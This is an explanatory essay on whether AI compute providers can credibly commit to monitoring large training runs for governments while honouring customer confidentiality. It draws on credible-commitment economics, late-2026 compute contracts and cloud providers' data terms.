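# Can Compute Providers Credibly Commit to Monitoring AI Training Without Breaking Customer Confidentiality?

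## What compute providers do and why they are asked to watch AI training

A compute provider is a company that rents out large numbers of AI chips. Microsoft, Amazon and Google do this as part of broader cloud businesses, while firms such as CoreWeave and Lambda specialise in running data centres for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI models, depend heavily on such companies.

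A compute provider's customers want nobody else to read what they put on the machines they rent. But a government that fears dangerous AI wants to know when somebody starts a very large training run, the computation that produces a new model. The provider is well placed to notice because the run happens on its hardware and appears on its invoices.

A provider that agreed to monitor AI training would be making two promises about the same machines. Its confidentiality promise to customers would be not to read their content, meaning their data, code, model weights and outputs. Its monitoring promise to governments, or the public, would be to detect and report dangerous training runs. It is not obvious that both audiences can believe the provider at once, because evidence that it sees enough to catch a dangerous run is also evidence that it sees much of what its customers are doing.

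### How a laboratory rents chips

Large models need many chips working together in one place, with a fast network between them and enough power and cooling. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres with tens of thousands of AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for this work, and says developers often rent because of the upfront cost of such buildings. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an estimate that the computation used in training grew 55-million-fold after 2010, far faster than hardware became cheaper.

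In the largest deals, a laboratory orders capacity years ahead, and the parties often measure it in electrical power. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the cloud company TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years. Under another contract, Amazon's cloud arm AWS is building clusters of Nvidia chips on a single network, which OpenAI says keeps delays between the connected systems low.

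What a provider can see depends on the kind of service it sells. One common product is the virtual machine, a computer that exists in software. A program called a hypervisor divides a physical server into one or more virtual machines, and each customer installs its own operating system and programs inside. The provider runs the hypervisor, which controls each virtual machine's memory, storage and network connections. On ordinary hardware, this control lets the provider read the virtual machine's memory, so a promise not to look depends on the provider's self-restraint.

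A bare-metal server is a whole physical machine that runs the customer's operating system directly, without the provider's hypervisor underneath. The provider therefore can't observe the machine through a hypervisor, but it still owns the building and can measure power draw and count the traffic through its network switches. It usually also keeps a small management processor on the server's board, which lets it check temperatures or restart the machine.

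In a managed service, the provider runs more of the software. A customer might hand over a training program and a dataset, and the provider's software then assigns the job to chips, restarts it if a chip fails and stores the results. The provider knows the job is a training run because the customer asked for one, and its systems handle the customer's content.

Heim and colleagues decide which services their proposal covers by how freely a customer can use the hardware. The proposal covers virtual machines and bare-metal servers ("infrastructure as a service") and some managed services ("platform as a service"). It doesn't cover selling access to a finished model ("software as a service"), because that customer uses somebody else's model and doesn't control the chips.

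### Training, inference and FLOP

Training sets or changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as to answer a question. The same chips can do both, and large customers do both all the time. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market prospectus that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. The research figure covers more than large training runs, so even a precise count of the chips a laboratory rents does not show the size of any one run.

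The usual measure of that size is the total number of floating-point operations. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the format computers use for decimals. A provider can estimate the total from its side of the contract:

$$\text{FLOP} \approx \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilisation}$$

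Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. A training run on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second, uses about $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP over 90 days at 40% utilisation.

The developer can calculate the same number without knowing anything about the chips. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Two of these compute the model's prediction, and four work out how to correct the weights. A model with 300 billion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens also needs about $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Inference takes only about two operations per weight per token because it skips the correction step.

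This is why the provider can estimate a run's size without inspecting the workload. Egan and Heim point out that providers already bill by the chip-hour, which can be converted into total operations. The conversion is imprecise because an invoice does not show utilisation. Without that figure, the provider in the example can calculate only a ceiling of $7.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, two and a half times the true total. Chip-hours alone also cannot distinguish a single long training run from three months of inference and small experiments.

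### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues describe four roles a compute provider could play for regulators: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing. The burden on the customer varies greatly among them.

Securing means protecting the customer's models, code and data from theft or sabotage. Customers already want this protection, and Heim and colleagues argue that governments also have reason to require it, because a stolen model could harm the public. They compare such a requirement with the security rules that US data centres already follow when they hold health or defence data.

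Record keeping means storing general information about how much computing each customer used. Providers already do much of this for billing and to manage their machines. Officials could also use the records to follow national trends in computing, and investigators could use them to trace an AI system back to a customer after an incident.

Verifying is more active, because the provider would check who the customer is, whether a job is training or inference, and how much computing it consumed. Heim and colleagues think this is likely feasible with non-confidential information that providers largely have. They are more cautious about more detailed questions, such as what data went into a model or whether its developer ran a particular safety test. In 2024 a provider could not answer those without direct access to the customer's code and data. The case for monitoring without reading that code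 and data therefore holds for questions about the size and type of a run, but is much weaker when a government asks what the model will be able to do.

Enforcing means limiting or cutting off access. A provider might refuse a developer that lacks a required licence, or shut down an AI system that has begun to spread like a computer worm.

Reporting to a government is separate from all of these. In many cases, Heim and colleagues would have the provider release its records only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. For a large training run, they say, regulators may want the provider to report without being asked. The monitoring promise involves this more demanding kind of reporting, because a government cannot request records of a run it doesn't know about.

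Governments have given private firms this kind of work before. Heim and colleagues mention airlines, which check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to board them, and banks, which keep records and look for illicit money flows. Their closest precedent is probably the law on child sexual abuse material, under which compute providers themselves have duties to detect and report. It shows that providers can monitor customers, but also that the monitoring may extend to content. Heim and colleagues' proposal is a conceptual model, and they list making workload classification robust to evasion among the problems still to solve.

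### Why the provider is the checkpoint

The main alternative to monitoring by compute providers is to ask developers what they are training. Heim and colleagues note that oversight often relies on this self-reporting, and that developers have growing incentives to obscure their answers. A provider that did not design the model can give a second account of the same training run.

Chips also suit regulation better than the other ingredients of AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to count, whereas a large cluster of chips takes up a building, and its owner can count the chips and deny access to them. Few companies own clusters this large, and each typically serves several AI firms. Only very large training jobs matter here, so a threshold based on computing use would exempt nearly all of a provider's customers.

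The clearest difference between renting out computing power and selling chips is that a provider can cut off a customer's access. Egan and Heim note that a seller cannot recall an exported chip or control what its new owner does with it, whereas a cloud provider can restrict or end remote access at any moment. They conclude that oversight through the cloud needs no sacrifice of privacy, because the provider already knows how much computing each customer uses. That seems right for counting chip-hours, but the argument does not extend to the other things a government might want to learn.

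Developers can move their work to countries with looser rules, which limits what monitoring by compute providers can achieve. For that reason, Heim and colleagues say the success of their scheme depends on several governments adopting it.

### Who rents from whom in late 2026

The market for AI computing is now very large and has few big participants. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally by an investment newsletter, attributes $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts to OpenAI and $671.5 billion to Anthropic. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon are the suppliers for a little over half of the total. These are face values that include optional maximums, so they are a better guide to each company's share than to future spending.

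Anthropic's prospectus gives the clearest view of a single customer's compute purchases. 每经网's *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (2026), a Chinese business outlet's summary of the October filing, lists the commitments by supplier. A later filing raised the totals for Microsoft and Google, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (2026). Anthropic's deals with SpaceX, a newer supplier, were signed between May and October and are worth up to $120.5 billion, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). OpenAI has announced a $250 billion purchase from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and has added $100 billion to an earlier $38 billion agreement with AWS.

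| Provider | Builds its own large models? | Customers and commitments | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes (MAI) | OpenAI, $250 billion; Anthropic, $49.2 billion | OpenAI; 东方财富网 |
| Amazon | Yes (Nova) | OpenAI, $138 billion; Anthropic, at least $110 billion | OpenAI; 每经网 |
| Google | Yes (Gemini) | Anthropic, $121.6 billion | 东方财富网 |
| SpaceX | Yes (Grok) | Anthropic, up to $120.5 billion | Forlini |
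| Oracle | No | OpenAI, about $300 billion | AIStockWire |
| Nscale | No | Anthropic, up to $44.6 billion | 每经网 |
| Lambda | No | Anthropic, about $41.3 billion | 每经网 |
| TensorWave | No | OpenAI, 457 megawatts | Dina |

Half of the providers in the table compete with the customers they would be watching, which gives those customers a reason to doubt the confidentiality promise. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs and use what they learn against it, Forlini reports. A provider can learn something useful about a rival without opening any files, such as how much computing the rival has ordered and when it will start using it.

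Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and also buy its products. Amazon is to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Converge Digest, and is also developing its own Nova models. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft has been free to pursue human-level AI on its own since it revised its terms with OpenAI in 2025, and it holds a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. That licence gives Microsoft a contractual right to some of what a confidentiality promise would normally cover.

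Oracle, by contrast, has no rival model to promote, but all of its contract value in AIStockWire's tally comes from OpenAI. In November it was still answering doubts about the financing, and insisted that the contract was fully funded after a $20 billion raise (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). If Oracle promised to monitor AI training, it would be promising to report on the customer it depends on most.

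It can also be unclear which company is the provider. Microsoft and Meta rent computing themselves, about $70.9 billion and $65.2 billion of it in the same tally, and AIStockWire notes that companies often resell capacity they have leased. SpaceX's AI unit held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. When one company resells another's machines, one firm may know the customer's name while the other reads the power meters, in which case a monitoring promise from either would cover only part of the relevant information.

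There are so few buyers that governments already know OpenAI and Anthropic train large models. Monitoring could also show when particular runs happen and how large they are, and it could reveal an unexpected customer.

### Developers that own their chips

Google trains Gemini on its own chips and SpaceX trains Grok in its own data centres, so no outside provider can monitor the training. SpaceX also leases computing to other companies, which helped its AI revenue nearly triple to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover firms that train on their own hardware, so that a company cannot escape a rule by labelling its computing as internal. Egan and Heim also see a case for including these firms and call for more research. But a firm that monitors itself has no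 outside customer whose confidentiality it must protect, and its reports to a government are still self-reports. Promises to monitor training and to keep customer information confidential therefore conflict only when one company trains on another company's machines.

Some customers are moving towards having their own data centres. Anthropic plans something close to this through a programme called Anthropic Direct, partly to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. Forlini reports that partner firms will secure the land and power and manage the sites, and that Anthropic will lease the computing from them. Those firms would still be on site, but how much they could see would depend on who runs the servers and the network.

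## What makes a promise credible

A provider may intend to keep both of its promises, but customers and government officials cannot observe its intentions. They can only judge whether it could break a promise and whether it would gain by doing so. Economists call a promise a credible commitment if the party making it either could not break it or would not gain by breaking it. Most of the theory comes from work on bargaining and on contracts between firms, where the standard examples are house sales, printing presses and car bodies.

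### Binding oneself

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000, and the seller knows both figures. If the buyer announces that he will go no higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. In Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $16,001 would now cost him $21,001, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

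The buyer has strengthened his position by making one of his own options worse. In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". But the bet does nothing unless the seller knows about it, and the seller might find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel it.

The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, where Schelling (1980) describes several ways to make a commitment. A driver can go too fast to stop and so remove the option of giving way. Somebody can hand a decision to an agent with different incentives, such as an insurance company. Or they can attach a penalty to going back on their word, as the house buyer does. The penalty has to be larger than what they would gain by going back, because a smaller one puts them at risk of a loss without persuading anyone.

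These tactics mostly work against the other side, whereas a promise is a commitment made to the other side. Schelling thinks a promise is necessary whenever an agreement leaves somebody with an incentive to cheat. He points out that companies have a legal right to be sued, which helps them borrow money because lenders can hold them to repayment. The person who receives a promise can also release the promiser from it. A laboratory could therefore agree in its contract that the provider may report the size of the laboratory's training runs, and the report would not break the provider's promise to the laboratory. But the laboratory could not release the provider from a promise made to a government.

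*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) distinguishes commitments that support an exchange from threats that one rival makes against another. Both usually involve specialised investments that are hard to reverse. As a working definition, a credible commitment is a promise that others can expect the promiser to keep, because breaking it is impossible or would leave the promiser worse off.

### Hold-up

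Specialised investments matter because they can let a partner exploit the firm that made them. In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) give the example of an owner who installs a printing press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and its purchase price works out at $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day for the same service.

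Once the press is in place, the first publisher can find an excuse to cut its payment to just above $3,500. The owner will keep printing, because every alternative is worse. The publisher can take the $2,000 difference from the owner, and economists call this kind of exploitation a hold-up. The owner can also hold up the publisher by threatening to remove the press unless it gets more money, because a newspaper has to come out tomorrow. That threat can work even if it's illegal, since the newspaper would lose a great deal before a court stepped in.

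Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, calls an asset specific when it is worth significantly more inside one business relationship than outside it. His main case is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. In 1919 Fisher was about to expand its factories to serve General Motors, which could later have threatened to buy elsewhere. General Motors therefore agreed to buy all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. To stop Fisher from exploiting that commitment, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6%, where cost excluded interest on capital.

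The contract protected Fisher's investment but later left General Motors exposed. In 1922 General Motors asked Fisher to build new body plants next to General Motors' assembly plants, a request the contract did not cover. Fisher resisted until General Motors agreed to pay for half the additional capital. The pricing formula stayed the same, so Fisher earned the old margin while putting up much less money. General Motors couldn't take its business elsewhere because it had promised not to. It bought the rest of Fisher in 1926.

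The economist Ronald Coase disputed this reading of the case. He argued that firms usually behave well because they care about future business, and he showed that Fisher did build its new plants of 1922–24 beside those of General Motors. Klein accepts that Fisher built the plants there but says that it used the threat of refusing to get a better deal, and that this deal was the hold-up. He adds that a hold-up requires no deceit, only an event that the contract does not cover and a temptation that outweighs the firm's concern for its reputation. A customer could therefore trust a compute provider's honesty completely and still worry about what the provider would do if circumstances changed.

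### A laboratory tied to one provider

A laboratory might sign a ten-year contract with a provider and spend two years writing low-level code for a chip that only this provider rents out. The code would be very valuable on the provider's machines but nearly useless elsewhere. Suppose the laboratory pays $100 million a month and another provider would charge the same. Switching would still cost the equivalent of another $15 million a month over the rest of the contract, because the laboratory would lose time and have to rewrite its code. The current provider could therefore make the laboratory worse off by almost $15 million a month before the laboratory would be better off leaving.

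The contract probably fixes the price, so the provider might exploit the laboratory in other ways. It could read a vague clause about security monitoring more broadly than the laboratory expected, or begin to collect measurements that neither side had thought of when they signed. This follows the Fisher Body pattern, except that the dispute would be over confidentiality instead of factory locations. A contract can list the data a provider may collect today, but it is much harder to list everything the provider might be able to learn in year eight.

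The laboratory can protect itself by keeping its code portable and buying from several suppliers, as Anthropic does. But portable code is unlikely to make full use of any one supplier's chips. Klein and colleagues note that firms afraid of a hold-up make fewer specialised investments, even when these would have been the most efficient choice.

The provider may also be tied to the laboratory. A data centre built for one tenant is a specific asset if nobody else would rent it at a similar price. If other customers are waiting for the same chips, the provider would lose little if the tenant left. Oracle looks more exposed because it depends heavily on OpenAI. A customer that important to its provider could make the provider reluctant to report it to a government without making any open threat.

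### When the supplier is also a rival

A provider that builds its own models has more to gain from breaking a confidentiality promise. Oracle could do little with a laboratory's training methods except sell them or use them in negotiations, whereas Google could apply them to Gemini. A provider also loses revenue when its customer shrinks, but one that competes with the customer may offset part of that loss by winning some of the customer's users.

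Amazon, Google and Microsoft do have a reason to keep a rival's files confidential. Many of their cloud customers have nothing to do with the race to build AI models, and some of them might leave if they learned that their provider had read those files. A specialist provider with a single large tenant has fewer such customers to lose. On this theory, a promise from a provider that competes with its customer has some value, but it needs more support than the same promise from a provider with no models of its own.

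Another answer is to stop depending on the supplier. Klein and colleagues expect common ownership to become more likely as the amount one side could take from the other grows, because contracts then become more expensive to write and enforce. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2024), in *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?*, reach a similar result in a formal model. The buyer signs a supply agreement with an independent firm when an investment involves large sunk costs but is not very specific to one buyer, and owns the asset when the investment is highly specific. Anthropic's plan to lease sites from partner firms moves toward ownership but stops short of it.

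### Three supports for a promise

Being unable to break a promise can make it credible. Some trucks carry a sign telling would-be robbers that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. Schelling compares this with the time lock on a bank vault and with university rules that forbid instructors to change a recorded grade. Threatening the driver, the banker or the instructor achieves nothing, because none of them can do what the other person wants. A compute provider would be in the same position if its machines could not show it the customer's data. This is the aim of trusted execution environments, which are hardware-protected areas designed to be unreadable by the operator.

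If a promiser is unable to break a promise, the promise holds however strong the temptation is, and nobody has to watch the promiser. But the audience needs a reason to believe that the promiser is unable to break it, since this is easy to claim falsely.

**A hostage.** In this literature a hostage is anything valuable that the promiser loses if it breaks its word, such as a cash bond. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, analyses it with a simple game. One player decides whether to trust the other, who then decides whether to honour or abuse that trust. Let $R$ be what the trusted player receives for honouring trust, $T$ the larger amount it receives for abusing it, and $K$ the value of the hostage. The hostage is large enough if

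$$K > T - R$$

Suppose a provider would earn $50 million from honest service, and $80 million if it also read the customer's files. A bond of more than $30 million would make honesty the better choice. Knowing this, the customer would sign the contract, and the provider would post the bond to win the business. But in Raub's basic game, the provider always loses the bond if it abuses trust. If it can read the files without anyone finding out, it keeps both the extra $30 million and the bond.

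Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, uses a model of supply contracts to show why a firm might volunteer a hostage. A supplier spends $k$ on equipment that is useless to anybody else, before it knows whether the buyer will confirm the order. Production then costs a further $v$. The buyer's value for the product turns out to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with equal probability. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge a price $p$ that covers the risk:

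$$p = v + \frac{k}{1-p}$$

With $v = 0.3$ and $k = 0.1$, the price is 0.5, and the buyer confirms half the time. If the buyer posts a hostage worth 0.1, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels, the supplier no longer bears the risk and can charge 0.4. The buyer then confirms whenever the product is worth more than 0.3 to it, because cancelling would cost it 0.1, and so takes delivery 70% of the time. Making cancellation costly for itself raises the buyer's expected gain from 0.125 to 0.145.

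Choosing a good hostage is hard. Schelling observes that a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he loves her. Money avoids this problem, but Williamson warns that the party holding it may try to engineer a breach to keep it. If a provider forfeited its bond to the customer, the customer would have a reason to allege snooping that never happened. Sending the bond to a charity would remove that reason, but the bond would then no longer compensate the customer for a real breach.

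A hostage doesn't have to be a formal bond. Klein and colleagues describe Tastee-Freez, an ice-cream franchise whose franchisees had to buy all their equipment except one patented part, which they rented for a dollar a month. Without that part, the rest was worth much less, so a franchisee that lost the franchise for letting quality slip also lost much of its investment. The arrangement also put franchisees at some risk, because the franchisor could threaten them with the same loss.

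**The value of future business.** A firm may keep its word because it wants more business. According to Klein and colleagues, customers pay somewhat more than it costs to serve them, and the firm keeps its promises as long as the extra income it expects is worth more than what it would gain by cheating once. Money spent on a brand name acts as a bond, since the brand loses its value if customers stop trusting the firm.

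The prospect of future punishment does less to make a promise credible if everybody knows when the relationship will end. Nothing deters cheating in the last period, so losing trust is no deterrent in the period before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A provider with many customers mostly escapes this problem because its reputation outlives any one contract. It may still meet what Raub calls a "golden opportunity", where cheating once is so attractive that future punishment is not enough to deter it. Access to the weights of a rival's best model might be one.

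Schelling adds that two sides can build trust by splitting a large exchange into small ones, so that neither risks much at a time. A laboratory could rent chips for minor experiments first and move its main training runs later. The laboratory learns from this only if it can find out how the provider behaved during the experiments. Schelling says the same of reputation, which cannot support a commitment if the outcome is secret or impossible to observe. A hostage has the same weakness, so inability to break the promise is the only one of these supports that works when no one can discover a breach.

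### The landlord's master key

A landlord keeps a master key to every flat in his building and promises to use it only if there is a fire. Is his promise credible?

An ordinary landlord who keeps a key to his tenants' apartments may well be credible when he promises not to go in. He has little to gain from looking at their furniture, and he would lose tenants if one of them came home early and caught him. Now suppose he owns a bakery, and the tenant upstairs is developing recipes for a competing one. He has the same key and has made the same promise, but he is much more tempted to break it. If he can go in while the tenant is away and leave everything as it was, he loses nothing by breaking the promise, so by the working definition it is not credible.

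This landlord may be perfectly honest and never open the door, but his promise still isn't credible by our definition, which depends on what the tenant has reason to expect. The tenant can't tell him apart from a dishonest landlord. If breaking his oath would hurt him more than the recipe would benefit him, his conscience is a kind of hostage, but the tenant can't measure it any better than the enemy court could measure the king's love for his daughter. The oath would be enough in a society Schelling imagines, where everyone regards the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding.

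In other cases, the landlord has to change the arrangement. He could give the key to the fire brigade, which has no motive to misuse it. He could also keep it in a sealed glass case in the hallway, much like the jeweller's shop window in an example Schelling borrows from Walter Lippmann. Anybody could break the glass, but if the tenants found it smashed and there had been no fire, they would know that someone had taken the key for another reason.

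A provider can credibly promise to access customer workloads only in emergencies if each access leaves a record customers can see and emergencies are rare. If a regulator asks the provider to detect dangerous training early, including training that triggers no alert, the provider has to inspect workloads routinely. The record then always shows access, and customers can't tell from it whether the provider checked for dangerous training or read their confidential information. An automated detector that reveals only an alert would avoid this problem, provided that what it measures is a good enough sign of the training the regulator cares about.

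### Why the two promises seem to conflict

A compute provider that agrees to monitor training is in much the same position as the landlord with daily inspections. The case against believing both of its promises has four premises:

1. To detect dangerous training runs, a provider has to learn facts about its customers' work.
2. A provider that can learn some facts can use the same ability to learn more.
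3. The customer cannot see how the provider uses that ability.
4. A promise is not credible if nobody can check it and the promiser would profit from breaking it.

If all four premises hold and the provider would profit from what it could read, its confidentiality promise is not credible. Each premise is open to dispute.

Egan and Heim argue that a provider can detect dangerous training runs from the billing records it already has, so it may not need to learn about customers' work. Their argument depends on whether the size of a run is a good enough guide to its danger.

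A landlord who keeps a key for emergencies can use it at any other time, so a limited ability can easily grow into a larger one. This is less of a risk with a power meter, which cannot display a customer's source code, and engineers can design other instruments that measure just as little. However, someone who studies a long series of these limited measurements may work out more than the designers expected.

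Customers may not be able to watch the provider themselves, but an independent auditor could inspect the monitoring system, or the hardware could issue a signed statement of which software it is running. Schelling also suggests writing agreements in terms of things that both sides can observe, even when they care about something else. For example, a contract could forbid the provider's staff to log in to certain machines, which is easier to check than a ban on misusing what they find there. Under any of these solutions, customers would still have to trust the auditor, the chip maker or whoever keeps the login records.

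A promise that no one can check and that is profitable to break is, almost by definition, not credible, so most of the dispute is over whether a real provider fits that description. Coase's argument about future business applies here, because a breach that looks undetectable can come out years later through a former employee, a lawsuit or a hack, and a provider with a large cloud business would have a lot to lose. But a provider can also break a promise without seeking profit, for instance because a court orders it to hand over data. Keeping the promise may then be more expensive than breaking it.

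By the same reasoning, the monitoring promise may not be credible. A provider that reports no dangerous runs for a year may have had none, or it may have overlooked one or kept quiet to please its largest customer. The government can't tell which. Schelling, writing about disarmament, says that enforcement needs both an authority that can punish and some way to tell whether punishment is due. A government has the authority, but to know when to use it, it would need an independent source of information about training runs, and it asked the provider because it had no such source.

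A provider that expects more business from a laboratory has a good reason to keep the laboratory's secrets, but an equally good reason not to report it.

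## What confidentiality covers: customer content, usage metadata and what can be inferred

A provider's confidentiality obligations depend on what it promised. Information is confidential when its holders may share it only with agreed recipients and use it only for agreed purposes. A precise promise therefore has to specify the information, the recipients, the purposes and any exceptions, while a general one such as "We keep your data confidential" leaves nearly all of these open.

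### Reading, learning and passing on

People often use "confidentiality" for three different promises: not to read customer content, not to learn a customer's secrets by any means, and not to pass on anything about the customer. A provider can keep any one of these promises while breaking another.

Suppose a technician watching the power readings for a laboratory's cluster notices that a three-month training run has stopped and restarted four times. Without opening a file, the technician now has good reason to think the laboratory's next model is in trouble. If the technician mentions this to a colleague who builds the provider's own models, the provider can use the information against its customer without any outsider learning of it. A malware scanner, by contrast, reads every file, but nobody learns anything if it keeps nothing and raises no alert. A provider that tells a government how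 many FLOP a customer used between March and June discloses information about the customer without reading any content.

A provider can monitor training and still keep a promise not to read customers' content, as long as usage records are enough to find the runs that matter. Monitoring conflicts with a promise never to pass anything on, unless the contract makes an exception for reports. A promise not to learn customers' secrets is hard to keep even without monitoring, because a provider has to measure the computing it sells, and those measurements can reveal secrets.

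### What the contracts protect

A lab that spends billions of dollars on computing probably negotiates its own contract, but the large cloud providers' published standard terms still show each provider's starting position.

The AWS Customer Agreement, last updated in June 2026, defines "Your Content" as the software, data, text, audio, video and images that a customer transfers to AWS, and "any computational results" the customer derives from them. This includes model weights, which are a computational result of training. AWS promises not to access or use this content except as necessary to run its services or obey the law, and not to disclose it to any government or third party unless the law or a binding order requires it.

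Chip-hours are not content under this definition. They fit better under "Individualized Usage Data", the term in AWS's separate Service Terms for data about a customer's use of the services that identifies the customer's account. AWS promises not to use such data to compete with the customer's products, which matters to Anthropic because Amazon develops its own models. But AWS may use information about how customers use its services to improve them, and this could be hard to separate from competing. For example, if Amazon learned from Anthropic's usage how to run a training cluster better, both AWS's customers and Amazon's own model developers would benefit.

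AWS's promise not to disclose data to governments covers only content. The universal part of the Service Terms makes no such promise about usage data, and the confidentiality clause in the Customer Agreement protects AWS's secrets but places no matching duty on AWS. AWS's privacy notice does limit what it may do with account information, such as names and billing details. Under these standard terms, though, a customer would struggle to show that AWS had broken its contract by telling a government how many chips the customer had used.

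AWS also keeps several powers that a monitoring provider might want. The Customer Agreement lets AWS suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer's activity poses a security risk to anyone, and lets it end the contract to comply with a government's request. The Service Terms require customers to supply information about their content when AWS reasonably asks for it to check compliance. A provider with such terms could ask a customer what it was training, and could probably suspend the customer for refusing to answer, without looking inside the machines.

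In its April 2025 data protection addendum, Microsoft (2025) defines "Customer Data" as all data and software that a customer provides to it through an online service. Unlike AWS, Microsoft doesn't mention computational results, but weights that a laboratory saves in its Azure storage probably count as data it has provided. Microsoft may process this data to deliver the service, fix faults and improve security. The customer also authorises Microsoft to calculate statistics about the data, "without accessing or analyzing the content", for its own business purposes, which include billing, sales commissions, capacity planning and product strategy. Product strategy might worry a laboratory whose provider sells a competing model.

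Microsoft's ban on disclosure is wider than AWS's. It covers Customer Data and any other data that counts as the customer's confidential information under the main contract. One such contract, Microsoft's *UK Public Sector Business and Services Agreement*, includes anything a reasonable person should understand to be confidential. The size of an unannounced training run seems to qualify. Under those terms, Microsoft could not volunteer the figure to a government, but it could report it with the customer's consent or under a legal duty.

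Google separates Customer Data, which customers provide for processing, from Service Data, which it collects or generates while running the service. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Privacy Notice*, in effect since April 2026, Service Data includes payments, configurations and technical details of usage. Google may use it to improve its services, recommend products and detect abuse, and may combine it with information from other Google products. Google may also disclose Service Data to protect public safety where the law permits, and this permission seems broad enough to cover a voluntary report of a dangerous training run.

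Google's privacy notice defines Service Data as personal information, and the power draw of 10,000 chips is not information about a person. The notice may therefore not cover such readings, in which case the customer's protection would depend on its main contract.

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for customer content | Your Content | Customer Data | Customer Data |
| Own uses of usage data or statistics | Improving services, but not competing with the customer | Billing, forecasting, capacity planning, product strategy | Billing, security, recommendations, improving services |
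| May it volunteer usage data to a government? | The standard terms contain no clear ban | Not if the data is the customer's confidential information | Yes, to protect public safety, where the data is personal information and the law permits |

The same report to the same government could therefore break one provider's contract and comply with another's. Providers can also change these terms. AWS may revise its agreement at any time by posting a new version, and customers accept it by continuing to use the services. Microsoft generally fixes the terms for the length of a subscription, which gives a customer some protection against the kind of exploitation Klein describes, but new terms apply at renewal. Microsoft used to give six months' notice before a new AI subcontractor could handle customer data, and in May 2026 it cut this to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update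 cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026).

### What a provider holds without opening anything

Heim and colleagues listed the data that providers hold about their customers. They drew on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers already collect it? |
|---|---|---|
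| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes |
| Billing records | Hardware requested, hours used | Yes |
| Readings from the cluster | Power consumption, network traffic between machines | Yes |
| Readings from each machine | How heavily the job uses the chips and their memory | Some do |
| The workload itself | Code, data, training settings | No |

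Customer information can include government identity documents, bank details, tax numbers and web cookies. Providers use their records to send bills, catch fraud, find faults and market new services, and they share some records with other companies to prevent fraud or reduce credit risk. The interviews also showed that providers often study readings from clusters and machines to understand what customers are running, so they can make their services more efficient. Providers therefore already do some of the observation that a monitoring promise would require, routinely and for their own business reasons.

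The "No" in the last row is more accurate about what providers ordinarily do than about what they could do. A provider can read the memory of an ordinary virtual machine, and its managed services have to handle customer data, although Heim and colleagues write that providers typically can't inspect code and data, by design.

How long a provider keeps its records also affects what can be inferred. Google Cloud deletes or anonymises most types of Service Data within 180 days, but typically keeps payment records for at least five years. If a government learned of a 90-day training run a year after it ended, Google could probably still work out from its invoices how many chips the customer had rented. But it might no longer have the readings that showed how busy those chips were, in which case it could give the government only an upper limit on the size of the run.

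### What usage data can reveal

Egan and Heim claim that oversight need not sacrifice privacy, but this depends on usage data being fairly harmless. Heim and colleagues say the information their proposal needs is non-confidential, but warn in a footnote that some metadata could expose details of a customer's data.

A provider can learn about a model without opening a file, because the physical signals a chip gives off can reveal facts about the model it is running. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia et al., 2022) used signals from a graphics chip to infer the number, type, size and order of a network's layers, which are its successive stages of calculation. It did not recover the weights. The experiments also involved finished models on single chips, and a training run spread over thousands of chips would be much harder to analyse this way.

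A rival could learn a good deal from much simpler records, such as the size, timing and hardware of an unannounced training run. These details could all be trade secrets. Under US law, business information can be a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

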